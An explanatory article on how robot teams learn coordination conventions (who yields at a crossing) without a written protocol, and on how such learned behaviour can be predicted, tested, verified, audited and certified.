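# Testing, auditing and certifying coordination that robots learn without a written protocol

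## What it means for robots to coordinate without a written protocol

Robots that share a room, a warehouse aisle or a load have to settle which robot moves first, which waits and which does each part of the work. Engineers have usually settled this in advance with a written protocol, an explicit rule or message format for who acts when. Robots can also learn to coordinate through training. What they learn is then stored only in the numbers inside a neural network, so anyone who wants to let these robots work near people has to check their coordination without a written rule to consult.

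In May 2026 the Californian company Figure released a video of two of its humanoid robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They opened doors, hung up clothes, pushed a chair under a desk and made the bed together from opposite sides. According to the accompanying post, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, both robots run a single learned policy, with no shared planner, central coordinator or messages between them. Each robot views the room through its own cameras and, Figure says, infers its partner's intent from motion alone. A comforter has no fixed shape and no natural line between the robots' halves, so each robot has to commit to a grip before it can detect the other's next pull, and correct itself tens of times per second as the fabric slides.

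That is the company's own account. Figure gives no success rate, number of attempts or description of failures, and it reports no trial in which either robot worked with a different partner. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* quotes the chief executive, Brett Adcock, as writing that the robots are better at the task than most humans, a comparison that would need those numbers to support it. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that an earlier Figure demonstration also came without error rates.

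Measurements for a later model, Helix 2.5, followed in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tried the model on household tasks in 30 homes where it had not been trained, and that it completed 56% of trials. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports 94 successes in 140 bed-making trials. Park describes one robot walking round to the far side of the bed, so this result is little evidence of how often two robots succeed together.

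### Policies, weights and rewards

A policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does. Here the function is a neural network, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes the weights until the behaviour is good enough by some measure. The network can be trained to copy recorded examples. It can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and a formula written by the designers returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well.

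Figure describes its coordination as learned from data, which puts it closer to copying. In the first version's demonstration, in February 2025, two robots running identical network weights put away groceries. Figure's *Helix* reports training on about 500 hours of data from people operating robots remotely, with a standard regression loss, which penalises the network for the distance between its output and the recorded action. People also steered the robots with prompts such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right", so part of the division of labour came from the instructions. For the bedroom demonstration, Figure does not say what instructions each robot received, so it is hard to judge how much of the coordination came from the policy itself.

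Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes reinforcement learning only for the low-level layer that handles balance and body control, which the company trained in simulation to track human movement. Figure says that adding new data was enough to produce the bedroom behaviours. The demonstration is therefore some evidence that a learned policy can coordinate two robots without messages, but it does not show what reinforcement learning would have produced.

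Much of the research on learned coordination does use trial and reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train several policies in an environment that the agents share. The usual mathematical model has the unlovely name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Tao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiMAD*, set it out for a team of N robots as follows. At time t the world is in a state s<sub>t</sub>. Robot i receives only a local observation o<sub>i</sub>, and its policy π<sub>i</sub> selects an action on the basis of the observations it has had so far. The next state depends on the actions of all the robots together. Training seeks the policies that maximise

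J(π) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ],

where a<sub>t</sub> is the joint action, R is the reward, γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over chance. R belongs to the team. It may penalise collisions and pay for finished work, and it can do both without a term for who should give way.

Most current work trains robots together and then lets them act separately, an approach called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant coordination model in the field. The learning algorithm may use the full state of the world and every robot's actions during training, but each robot has only its own sensors in operation. Robots can instead share everything at run time, but *Merging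 model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) notes that communication is burdensome where bandwidth is limited or delays are long.

Partial observation can lead a robot to average two good actions into a bad one. Suppose a robot sees an obstacle ahead and should pass on the left if a teammate is hidden behind it on one side, and on the right if the teammate is on the other. The robot's observation is the same in both cases. If the two good actions are μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub>, with probabilities w and 1 − w, a network trained to minimise squared error will learn to output their weighted average, wμ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)μ<sub>2</sub>, which may steer the robot straight into the obstacle.

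Tao and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They trained a policy with access to the whole map, recorded its actions, and then trained networks with only local sensing to reproduce them. In a task where three robots spread out to cover an arena, the network that averaged the plausible actions had 10.37 collisions per episode, while one that sampled a single plausible action had 0.55. With sampling, repeated runs from the same starting position took visibly different courses, so a tester who sees robot A give way in one run cannot conclude that it always will.

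### Silence, learned messages and copies

The robots in that experiment, like Figure's pair, exchange no messages, but they can still get information from each other in other ways. A robot can see its partner slow down, and two robots holding one sheet can pull on each other through it. Turning off messaging may therefore leave their coordination unchanged. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compares a learned message code, a hand-designed signal and an ideal "oracle" channel against sending no messages, using two rigidly coupled humanoids in a simulated arena. All three results were within 0.001 of the result without messages.

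In other systems the robots do exchange messages, but nobody has assigned the messages a meaning. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which every agent broadcasts a message and then selects its action from its own observation and all the messages it has received. Training can shape both what agents send and how they respond. A certain string of numbers may come to precede braking, but sometimes training produces no useful signal. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* describes a hand-designed sender that performs better with two bits than a learned sender does with the same two bits. Engineers can log learned messages, which is an advantage over having no messages to inspect, but the log does not show what the messages mean.

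In an intermediate case, people choose the channel's purpose, so an engineer at least knows what it is for. *CoDDP* (2026), a system for two robot arms trained from demonstrations, gives each arm access to information about its partner's progress so that they can stay coordinated when one lags.

It also matters whether the robots run copies of one network or networks that engineers trained separately. Copies share one set of weights, so there is only one set to examine, and each copy trained only with other copies. They can still behave differently at the same moment, because each has its own observations and, in the system of Tao and colleagues, its own memory of the episode. With separately trained networks, the coordination depends on two sets of weights, and examining one alone may reveal very little. In both cases the robots have a convention, a regular way of resolving an encounter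 that works only because the other agents follow it too. Driving on the left is a convention in this sense, and it is dangerous in France because other drivers there keep to the right.

### What the text of a protocol is good for

Large airliners, by contrast, use a written protocol to avoid collisions, as part of a system called TCAS II. When two equipped aircraft come too close, the unit on one selects a vertical direction, such as a climb, and transmits that choice to the other aircraft, whose unit then selects a descent. Each unit advises its own pilots of the direction to take. If both units pick the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it works because the designers wrote it down and every manufacturer builds to it.

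A written protocol doesn't require a central controller. The two TCAS units have none, and neither do robot teams that divide up work by auction. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) describes these auction methods, in which robots bid for tasks, claim them and converge on an assignment. Figure's claim of "no central coordinator" is therefore weaker than a claim of "no written rule", though the two are easy to confuse.

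Reviewers can read a written protocol before anything flies and ask what happens in a tie. Testers can use it to work out the correct outcome of an encounter and compare that with what the equipment did. After an accident, investigators can ask whether somebody didn't follow the rule or the rule itself was bad.

In 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision avoidance system, TCAS, had advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Investigators could identify the moment when the crew departed from the advisory. They also found that the international rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, a fault that somebody could then correct by rewriting a paragraph.

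A learned convention has no written rule for who should wait. If two robots bump into each other over a bed, the recordings will show what each did but not which was in the wrong, so somebody has to supply the standard afterwards. A written protocol sets that standard in advance, though it does not guarantee good behaviour, as the Überlingen collision showed.

### Two robots at a crossing

In a simple example, two warehouse corridors meet in a square that has room for one robot. Robot A approaches from the south and robot B from the west. The square is the conflict zone, the space that both robots need but cannot safely occupy at once. B defers to A if it slows down, waits or detours so that A passes first.

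The first requirement is that A and B are never in the square together. This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, and a single recording of both robots in the square refutes it. Robots that both stop short of the square and stay there for ever satisfy this property, but they are in deadlock, each blocking the other. Ruling out deadlock requires a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens, which here means that each robot gets through. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because the robots might still move later. In practice, engineers set a deadline, such as 30 seconds, and a recording can then show that the robots missed it.

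Measuring only collisions or only task success can mislead badly. In a box-pushing task, Tao and colleagues compared their method with robots that had learned directly from local observations. Those robots had about half as many collisions (1.17 per episode against 2.37) but succeeded in only 18% of episodes, against 72.2%. The researchers attribute the lower collision count to the robots usually failing to gather round the box, which gave them fewer chances to hit one another.

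People who say that they have "checked" the crossing may mean any of five things.

| Word | What it claims | An example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | What the robots will do in a given situation | A will go first if it arrives half a second earlier |
| Test | What happened in the runs that somebody carried out | In 10,000 simulated encounters there was no collision |
| Verify | What a proof establishes for every case within a stated model | From any start in this region, at up to 1 metre per second, the model allows no collision |
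| Audit | What an examiner finds on comparing the system and its records with stated criteria | The robots carry the same weights that the maker tested, and the test records include the failures |
| Certify | What a responsible body decides about fitness for a stated use | These robots may operate in this warehouse, at this speed |

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. An observer may predict very accurately that two robots will collide. Ten thousand runs without a failure don't guarantee that the next one will succeed, particularly if it starts from a position that the simulation never produced. A policy can pass an audit of its paperwork and still deadlock regularly.

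The value of verification depends heavily on what the proof covers. Standard methods prove limits on a neural network's output for a fixed set of inputs. That is not enough for a crossing, because B's braking changes what A sees and does, which in turn changes what B sees. This feedback between the policies and the physical world is called the closed loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies a basic mismatch between classical methods, which deal with static inputs, and learned policies, whose correctness depends on histories, interactions and closed-loop dynamics. A proof that A's network brakes for every picture of a robot in the square would be useful, but it would not show whether B ever gets across. Even a proof about the whole loop holds only for the floor, brakes and sensors in the model.

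Certification also requires a decision and someone accountable for it. The certifying body must specify which of the other claims it needs, how strong each must be, and for what use. In some settings, the law sets some of these requirements.

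## How training produces a rule about who gives way

Chicken, also called hawk–dove, is game theorists' standard model of two parties who need the same stretch of road at the same time. It fits the warehouse crossing if robots A and B each decide once, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot earns 3 for going while the other yields, and 1 for yielding while the other goes. If both yield, neither earns anything. If both go, they collide and each loses 10.

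| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A −10, B −10 | A 3, B 1 |
| **A yields** | A 1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B always yields, A earns 3 by going and nothing by yielding, so A does better by going. If A always goes, B loses 10 by going and earns 1 by yielding, so B does better by yielding. Neither robot can gain by changing its own choice alone, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning holds with the names swapped, so the crossing has a second stable outcome, in which B goes and A yields.

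In another equilibrium, both robots go with the same probability p. Going then earns an average of −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p, and yielding earns p. The two are equal when p = 3/14, or about 21%. Both robots then go and collide in (3/14)² = 4.6% of encounters, both yield in (11/14)² = 61.7%, and one goes while the other yields in the remaining 33.7%. Each robot earns about 0.21 per encounter, much less than the 1 that even the yielding robot earns when the roles are fixed. If robots that had both yielded kept trying with the same probability until at least one went, 12% of encounters would end in a collision.

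### Small differences grow during training

A learning algorithm shifts each policy a little towards whichever action has recently brought more reward, rather than working out equilibria in this way. Suppose that A and B have separate policies and both start by going half the time. Going then brings an average reward of −3.5 and yielding brings 0.5, so their probabilities of going both fall towards 3/14.

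Chance will keep the two probabilities from being exactly equal. If A goes 25% of the time and B 18%, A's average reward is 0.66 for going and 0.18 for yielding, so training makes A go more often. B's average reward is -0.25 for going and 0.25 for yielding, so training makes B yield more often. Each change increases the other robot's incentive to keep shifting, until A always goes and B always yields. If B had been at 25% and A at 18%, B would have ended up always going and A always yielding.

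With a single team reward, as in the Dec-POMDP model, a clean pass is worth 3 + 1 = 4 whichever robot goes first, so both role assignments have the same value of J. One could have a higher value only if the robots differed in a way that affected the payoffs, for instance if A carried a heavier load and lost more time by braking.

### Identical robots with identical views

The gap between 25% and 18% can open only if something distinguishes A from B. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, examine what happens when nothing does. Many teams run copies of one policy π. If that policy is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same action for the same observation, and the two robots' observations o<sub>A</sub> and o<sub>B</sub> are equal, then

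π(o<sub>A</sub>) = π(o<sub>B</sub>).

Two robots that run the same calculation on the same numbers will either both go or both yield. Longer training cannot change this, and memory does not help if the robots have had the same history.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with the XOR game, in which two agents succeed only if they choose different actions. Six standard training methods with a shared policy scored 0 when each agent took its most probable action. When the agents instead chose randomly, using the network's probabilities, they succeeded half the time, the same rate as if they had tossed coins.

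Engineers often switch off this random drawing when they deploy a policy, to make its behaviour repeatable. Two indistinguishable robots at the crossing would then both stop short of the square and wait forever, because yielding is the more probable action (11/14) in the symmetric equilibrium. Random drawing with a team reward is not much better. If the team gains 4 for a clean pass and loses 20 for a collision, two indistinguishable robots do best when each goes with probability 1/7, and both then wait in 73% of encounters.

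The robots therefore need a difference between them that their policies can use. Finding or creating one is called *symmetry breaking*. The difference can be in their weights, labels, positions or random numbers, and its source affects what kind of rule the robots end up with.

### Separate weights

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents, each with its own network. The agents started at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid and had to reach the opposite side. They faced each other in one version, and their paths crossed at right angles in the other. Each agent received a reward for reaching its target edge, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. Both could see the whole grid, including each other, and their starting positions were symmetric.

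In both versions, one agent learned to drive straight to its target and the other learned to give way, moving aside when they met head-on and waiting when their paths crossed. The researchers had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents went slightly out of their way.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this by the order in which the agents learned. Early in training, both moved more or less at random. Whichever agent happened to reach its target first began to straighten its route, and the other then had to learn while its partner drove straight at the crossing. As in the example above, going straight past a yielding partner has the best payoff, avoiding has the second best and colliding has the worst.

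The paper describes the strategies the agents learned but doesn't report a collision rate or the number of training runs, so it shows that this outcome can occur but not how often. It is still a clear case of a rule tied to a particular network. "The network in robot 1 goes first" would correctly describe the pair, but it wouldn't predict what two robots would do if both ran that network.

### Labels, crowding and scale

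Engineers who want the efficiency of one shared network can add an identifying number to each robot's observation. The network then receives different inputs in robot 1 and robot 2, so training can produce different behaviour in each.

Yamaguchi (2025) used labels in this way in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of when coordination forms at all. Agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal, earning 1 on arrival and losing 0.005 per step. The grids were 8 to 32 squares a side, and agents filled between about 3% and 50% of the squares. Yamaguchi trained the agents 50 times for each of 19 combinations of grid size and density. The study measured how often all the agents reached the goal and how steady the learning was, judged by how much the network's errors in predicting future reward varied.

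Success was high and learning was steady on small, sparse grids, while agents on large or crowded grids jammed and almost never succeeded. In a fragile region between these extremes, coordination formed, collapsed and formed again. The change could be abrupt. Training settled quickly with 16 agents on a grid 16 squares wide, but with 18 agents on a grid 24 squares wide, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed throughout training, even though that grid was less crowded.

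Yamaguchi attributes the instability to *kernel drift*: as each agent's policy changes during learning, the same actions by other agents start to have different consequences. Removing the labels stopped this drift but also removed the coordinated region. In 25 runs per condition on the two smaller grids, success stayed flat across densities.

Yamaguchi set the thresholds for "high" success and steadiness at the 60th percentile of the study's own results, so a different selection of grids would move the boundaries of these regions. The task had one shared goal and no crossing, so it is evidence about whether agents learn to coordinate, not about who gives way. A warehouse team that trained well with 16 robots may not do so with 18 on a larger floor.

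### Position

A shared network can also use the difference between the robots' views. At the crossing, A drives north and has B on its left, while B drives east and has A on its right. Training could therefore produce the rule "yield to a robot on your right", and B would wait without any label. The rule fails if four robots arrive together from four sides, because each has a robot on its right and all four wait.

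A robot's position can also convey information to its teammates. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, simulated a chase in which the pursuers could observe one another's positions but sent no messages. They estimated that each pursuer's position conveyed up to 0.375 bits per time step to its teammates, compared with at most 0.15 bits with other training methods. Deciding which of two robots goes first takes one bit, so a few time steps of visible movement could in principle be enough.

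A head-on meeting in a wide corridor is different because both robots can do the same thing. They pass each other as long as both steer to their own right or both steer to their own left.

This happened in the most ambitious physical experiment on the subject so far, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*. They trained a single navigation policy for four-legged robots. Each robot knew its own goal and speed and had a forward-facing depth camera, whose image the policy received at only 16 by 12 pixels. It had no map and exchanged no messages. During training, 96 robots moved together in each of four simulated environments. The researchers ran a realistic simulation forwards, then used a much simpler model of the physics to calculate how each action should have changed, instead of using ordinary trial and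 reward.

Training minimised a formula with eight terms, which covered matching the target velocity, slowing down near obstacles, not touching them, limiting speed, limiting acceleration, moving in the direction the robot faced, facing the target and not dawdling. None of the terms dealt with which side to pass on, queuing or taking turns.

Zhang and colleagues report that when two groups of robots met, the robots consistently gave way to the right, even those at the tail of a group. Two teams of three robots swapped ends of a real bridge this way, running the same policy without further training. The robots also paused in open space before entering a passage that others were using. A policy trained with one robot alone did worse in the same simulated crowds, which suggests that the robots learned to make way for each other by training together.

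Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping right reduces collisions and helps robots make progress in crowds. That explains well why the robots keep to one side, but a mirror-image policy that keeps left would score the same on all eight terms, provided the training scenes had no bias to one side. The researchers don't report whether repeating the training ever produced robots that keep left. They also don't count the encounters in which a robot yielded to the right, so "consistently" is their description of what they observed, not a measured rate.

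All 128 robots got through a simulated maze, and in larger groups of up to 512, fewer than 3% failed. Some failed because they suddenly retreated when another robot came into view, and were hit or fell over. In a round enclosure with two exits, robots between the exits could be squeezed from both sides until they could see neither exit, and one of 96 was still stuck there when time ran out. What the robots had learned about making way was little help when a robot's camera showed only its neighbours.

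### A random number

If nothing else distinguishes the robots, they can draw lots. Patil and colleagues propose that each agent draw a random number at every time step and broadcast it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent's network ignores those ranked below it, so the top agent considers only the task while the others also take account of the agents above them. At the crossing, the robot with the higher number would go. Every encounter would be a clean pass, and each robot would earn 2 on average, about nine times as much as in the symmetric equilibrium. Two robots drawing one random bit each would tie half the time, but with ten bits each they would tie about once in a thousand draws.

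The method scored 1.0 in the XOR game. Replacing the ranking with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, brought the score back to the level of the standard methods. Randomness helps only if the agents can see one another's draws and interpret them the same way. Sharing the draws requires a message, so this method would not suit robots that must work without communicating.

Agents did not need the ranking in a task where they collected food that kept reappearing in random places, because their surroundings already gave each agent a different view. The ranking did help in a simulated battle with larger teams than in training, where agents with it won 49.7% of battles and agents without it won none. In the scenario they trained on, however, agents with the ranking were less successful than those without it (83.2% against 100%). Even with the ranking, agents trained in pairs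 on a three-action version of the XOR game failed completely in a team of three, and training with five agents did not converge.

The agent with the lower number defers, and because the agents draw new numbers at every step, the roles keep changing. An auditor who checked only whether A defers to B would find that it does so about half the time, and might conclude that the team had no rule. The auditor would have to record the numbers to discover the rule.

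### What a designer can know before training

A designer who trains robots together in a shared space, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions, can reasonably expect some convention to form. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents in each of 20 runs of a traffic game on a grid. Agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent placed in a group with the other convention did badly. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) also reports that agents learned to follow lanes without being given a rule to do so.

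Training can fail to produce a rule about who gives way. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention in a footnote that they had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 training episodes, because otherwise agents could get stuck never moving. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle in which agents trained on the task reward alone did not develop behaviour suited to their different roles. Agents developed it when the researchers added reward terms for predictable outcomes, aligned values and awareness of who had the advantage.

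Predicting which convention will form is much harder. If the options are mirror images, as with left and right, their payoffs are equal and don't help predict the outcome. Even when one option has a higher payoff, it may be the least likely to form. In another game that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested, two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag together for 5 each. Ordinary training never led them to hunt the stag, because hunting earns no reward while the partner is still bad at it.

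Designers have some influence over how arbitrary the result is. Many algorithms include a bonus for *entropy*, which rewards a policy for keeping its choice of action random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, varied the size of this bonus in a small game. Two agents earned 2 if both chose action 1 or both chose action 2, lost 2 if one chose action 1 and the other action 2, and earned 1 if either chose a safe third action. With a small bonus, training settled arbitrarily on action 1 or action 2, which were equally good. When the bonus's weight exceeded a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2, every run settled on the safe action.

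Forkel and colleagues proved that any Dec-POMDP has such a threshold, above which training reaches the same policies from every starting point. The proof assumes a table of probabilities rather than a neural network, and updates that are calculated exactly rather than estimated with noise, as they are in practice. An earlier version also covered noisy updates, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it. Their experiments with neural networks mostly matched the theory, but in the cooperative card game Yokai, runs agreed with one another only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play well.

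The same remedy would do harm at the crossing. A large enough bonus would give A and B the same probability of going, always below one half. If each robot then took its more probable action, both would wait. The robots need an arbitrary choice of who gives way, and somebody has to make it or leave it to chance.

Training robots to follow a passing rule can take little effort. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) added a small penalty whenever another agent was in a position that a right-hand rule would avoid. Within 700 training episodes, the agents passed on the right in every validation case. When the penalty was reversed, agents trained from the same initial weights passed on the left. In effect, the designers specified which side to pass on, and the agents learned when to turn and how far.

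Without the penalty, it was hard to predict when the convention would hold. Two agents trained only to arrive quickly without colliding passed each other on the right when they swapped places head-on, even if one started slightly to the side. With a larger offset they passed on the left, because that route was shorter. Two agents of different sizes and speeds also passed on the left. Chen and colleagues found that the behaviour depended largely on the network's initial weights and the randomly generated training cases. A tester who tried only identical robots starting nearly in line would have wrongly concluded that a mixed fleet would also pass on the right.

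## Turning deference into a property that can be checked

Nobody wrote a rule for which robot goes first at the crossing, so a tester who sees robot B wait cannot judge whether it should have. The tester first has to write a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, either by watching the robots or by borrowing a rule that people already follow.

A checker who derives a rule from watching the robots needs to test it on new encounters. If the checker sees the later arrival wait in 100 encounters and adopts that as the rule, those same encounters are no evidence that the robots obey it. The new encounters should include kinds that the first set lacked, such as the off-centre meetings in which Chen and colleagues' agents switched sides.

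### Borrowing a rule from ships and roads

Ships also cross paths, and the international collision regulations (COLREGs) set in advance which one gives way. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), which describes a simulator for training uncrewed boats, quotes the rules. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action". The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed. At the warehouse crossing, B has A on its right, so B would give way under the same rule.

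A checker still has to define how early a vessel must give way. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard quantitative definitions in the regulations, so engineers choose their own numbers. Krasowski and Althoff did this in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adapts their version. There, an encounter has to last for a time t<sub>p</sub> before the rule applies. The give-way vessel must then manoeuvre within a time t<sub>m</sub>, so as to remove the risk of collision within 2t<sub>m</sub>. The same ship on the same course could therefore pass with t<sub>m</sub> set to 60 seconds but fail with it set to 30.

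Road rules raise the same difficulty. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) translates part of Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code as

□(watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC)).

In words, whenever the autonomous vehicle AV is watching road user RU at junction JC and RU is crossing, AV gives way. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calls this step codification and separates it from concretisation, which means deciding what each term measures. The formula only codifies the rule, so it doesn't settle whether slowing from 1 metre per second to 0.8 counts as giving way.

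A borrowed rule may also not cover situations robots meet every day. According to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), the COLREGs provide only pairwise rules and do not explicitly cover encounters of more than two vessels. If four robots reached the crossing together, Rule 15 would leave them all waiting.

Robots can break a borrowed rule and still be safe among themselves. A team of robots that always keep left would fail a keep-right test even if they never collided. The failure matters if they will meet people or machines that keep right, and it may matter legally.

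### Recognising a yield in recorded motion

Whichever way the checker gets the rule, somebody has to decide from recorded positions whether a robot yielded. Gopinath, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving*, published an algorithm for doing this. They needed examples of yielding for a system that coaches drivers, and searched the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, with positions every 0.1 seconds. For each pair of vehicles, the algorithm asks whether vehicle i yielded to vehicle j. It accepts the pair if all of these conditions hold:

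1. Strips reaching 0.5 metres to either side of the two paths overlap. The overlap serves as the conflict zone.
2. Both vehicles enter the zone, and j enters first.
3. Vehicle i reaches its lowest speed before it enters.
4. Each vehicle travels more than 5 metres before entering.
5. The gap between the two entries is shorter than a chosen limit.
6. Vehicle j starts more than 5 metres from i's approach path, which helps to exclude cars that merely follow each other down a lane.

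Suppose the zone at the warehouse crossing is 2 metres across, after allowing for the robots' size. A starts 8 metres from its edge and B 8.5 metres, both moving at 1 metre per second. A keeps its speed, enters at 8.0 seconds and leaves at 10.0. After 5 seconds B slows to half speed for 4.2 seconds, then speeds up again and enters at 10.6. (The example ignores the time B needs to change speed.) B meets every condition, with a gap of 2.6 seconds between the entries.

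The filter suits its original purpose because human drivers seldom crash, but it is too lenient for robots under test, which may well crash. Suppose B starts a little slower, speeds up all the way and enters at 8.5 seconds, while A is still in the square. B's speed is lowest at the start of the recording, before it enters, so the filter accepts a probable collision as a yield. A checker could prevent this by requiring B to slow down by a minimum amount, such as 0.5 metres per second, and to enter only after A has left.

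The filter also misses some real deference, because if B steers round A, their paths may never overlap. It discards encounters in which both robots stop short of the square, so a success rate based on the remaining encounters would leave out every deadlock.

The algorithm can give an answer only after the encounter is over. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that a driver is about to yield. It uses relative distance, speed and acceleration, plus a measure of how much progress the driver allows others compared with its own. The estimate helps a car decide whether to change lanes. To reach a verdict, a checker would still have to choose how high the probability must be for the driver to count as yielding.

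### An early measure of right of way

In 2020, *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* used a simpler measure of right of way, which was whether the car that arrived at an intersection first also left first. Simulated cars sharing one network earned 1 for reaching their destination and lost 1 for a collision, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and for distance still to go. Both cars in a collision received the same penalty, and the researchers did not try to work out which was responsible. By the end of training, the cars followed the first-come, first-served rule 85.25 ± 8.9% of the time. Error bars in the accompanying graph extend half a standard deviation each way, so if the 8.9 does too, the standard deviation is about 18 percentage points.

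The formal definition has a slip in it. With t<sub>a</sub> for arrival and t<sub>d</sub> for departure, it picks out pairs of cars in which

(t<sub>a</sub>)<sub>i</sub> < (t<sub>a</sub>)<sub>j</sub> and (t<sub>d</sub>)<sub>i</sub> > (t<sub>d</sub>)<sub>j</sub>,

and concludes that car i did not respect car j's right of way. But i arrived first, so the right of way was i's, and j failed to respect it. The share of pairs that break the rule is the same either way. Anyone who used the definition to find out which cars misbehave would blame the wrong ones.

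A more serious weakness is that cars can satisfy the rule without responding to each other. Two cars that take equally long to cross will leave in the order they arrived. If B had not slowed in the warehouse example, it would have entered at 8.5 seconds and left at 10.5, half a second after A each time. That satisfies the rule, even though the robots would have shared the square for a second and a half. (In the study, a collision stopped the cars involved.) The simulated intersection also had traffic signals, so a car may have left first because its light was green. The 85% is evidence that cars usually left in the order they arrived, but it is weak evidence of how often one deferred to another.

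### Four properties

Temporal logic lets a checker write such requirements without this kind of ambiguity. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G for "always" (also written □) and F for "eventually". Suppose each run contains one encounter between robots A and B. A conflict, c, begins when they would be in the zone together if both kept their current path and speed. Let z<sub>A</sub> mean that A is in the zone, d<sub>A</sub> that A has passed through it, and y<sub>A</sub> that A yields, which requires B to pass first. The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of two statements is true.

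| Property | In temporal logic | Deadlocked pair | Pair that draws lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots are never in the zone together | G ¬(z<sub>A</sub> ∧ z<sub>B</sub>) | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Every conflict eventually clears | G (c → F (d<sub>A</sub> ∧ d<sub>B</sub>)) | Fails | Satisfies |
| Exactly one robot yields | G (c → (F y<sub>A</sub> ⊕ F y<sub>B</sub>)) | Fails | Satisfies |
| The same situation gives the same roles | For all runs r and r′ that start alike: F y<sub>A</sub> in r ↔ F y<sub>A</sub> in r′, and likewise for B | Satisfies | Fails |

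A pair that always deadlocks never collides, and it satisfies the fourth property because it behaves consistently, with neither robot yielding in any run. A tester who checked only for collisions and predictable behaviour would approve the pair, even though both robots stop permanently in every run. The pair fails the third property because neither robot lets the other pass. It would also fail if the checker counted slowing down as yielding, because both robots would then have yielded.

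The checker's definition of a conflict matters just as much. Under the definition above, two robots' approach counts as a conflict even if they later deadlock. If a conflict began only once both robots had entered the zone, as in the filter for yields, a deadlock would never count as one. The second and third properties would then hold for the deadlocked pair because there would be no conflict for them to apply to.

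The first two properties matter most for safety and usefulness. Robots can break the third harmlessly, for instance if A speeds up and clears the square just before B arrives, so neither has to give way. The third and fourth properties are more useful to people who work beside the robots or audit them, who can use them to predict which robot will wait.

Unlike the first three, the fourth property compares two runs, so no single recording can violate it. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express it because that logic describes one run at a time, but logicians have extended the logic to sets of runs for such cases. The checker also has to decide what must match for two runs to "start alike". The agents of Patil and colleagues fail this property if only positions and speeds must match, but satisfy it if their random numbers must match too.

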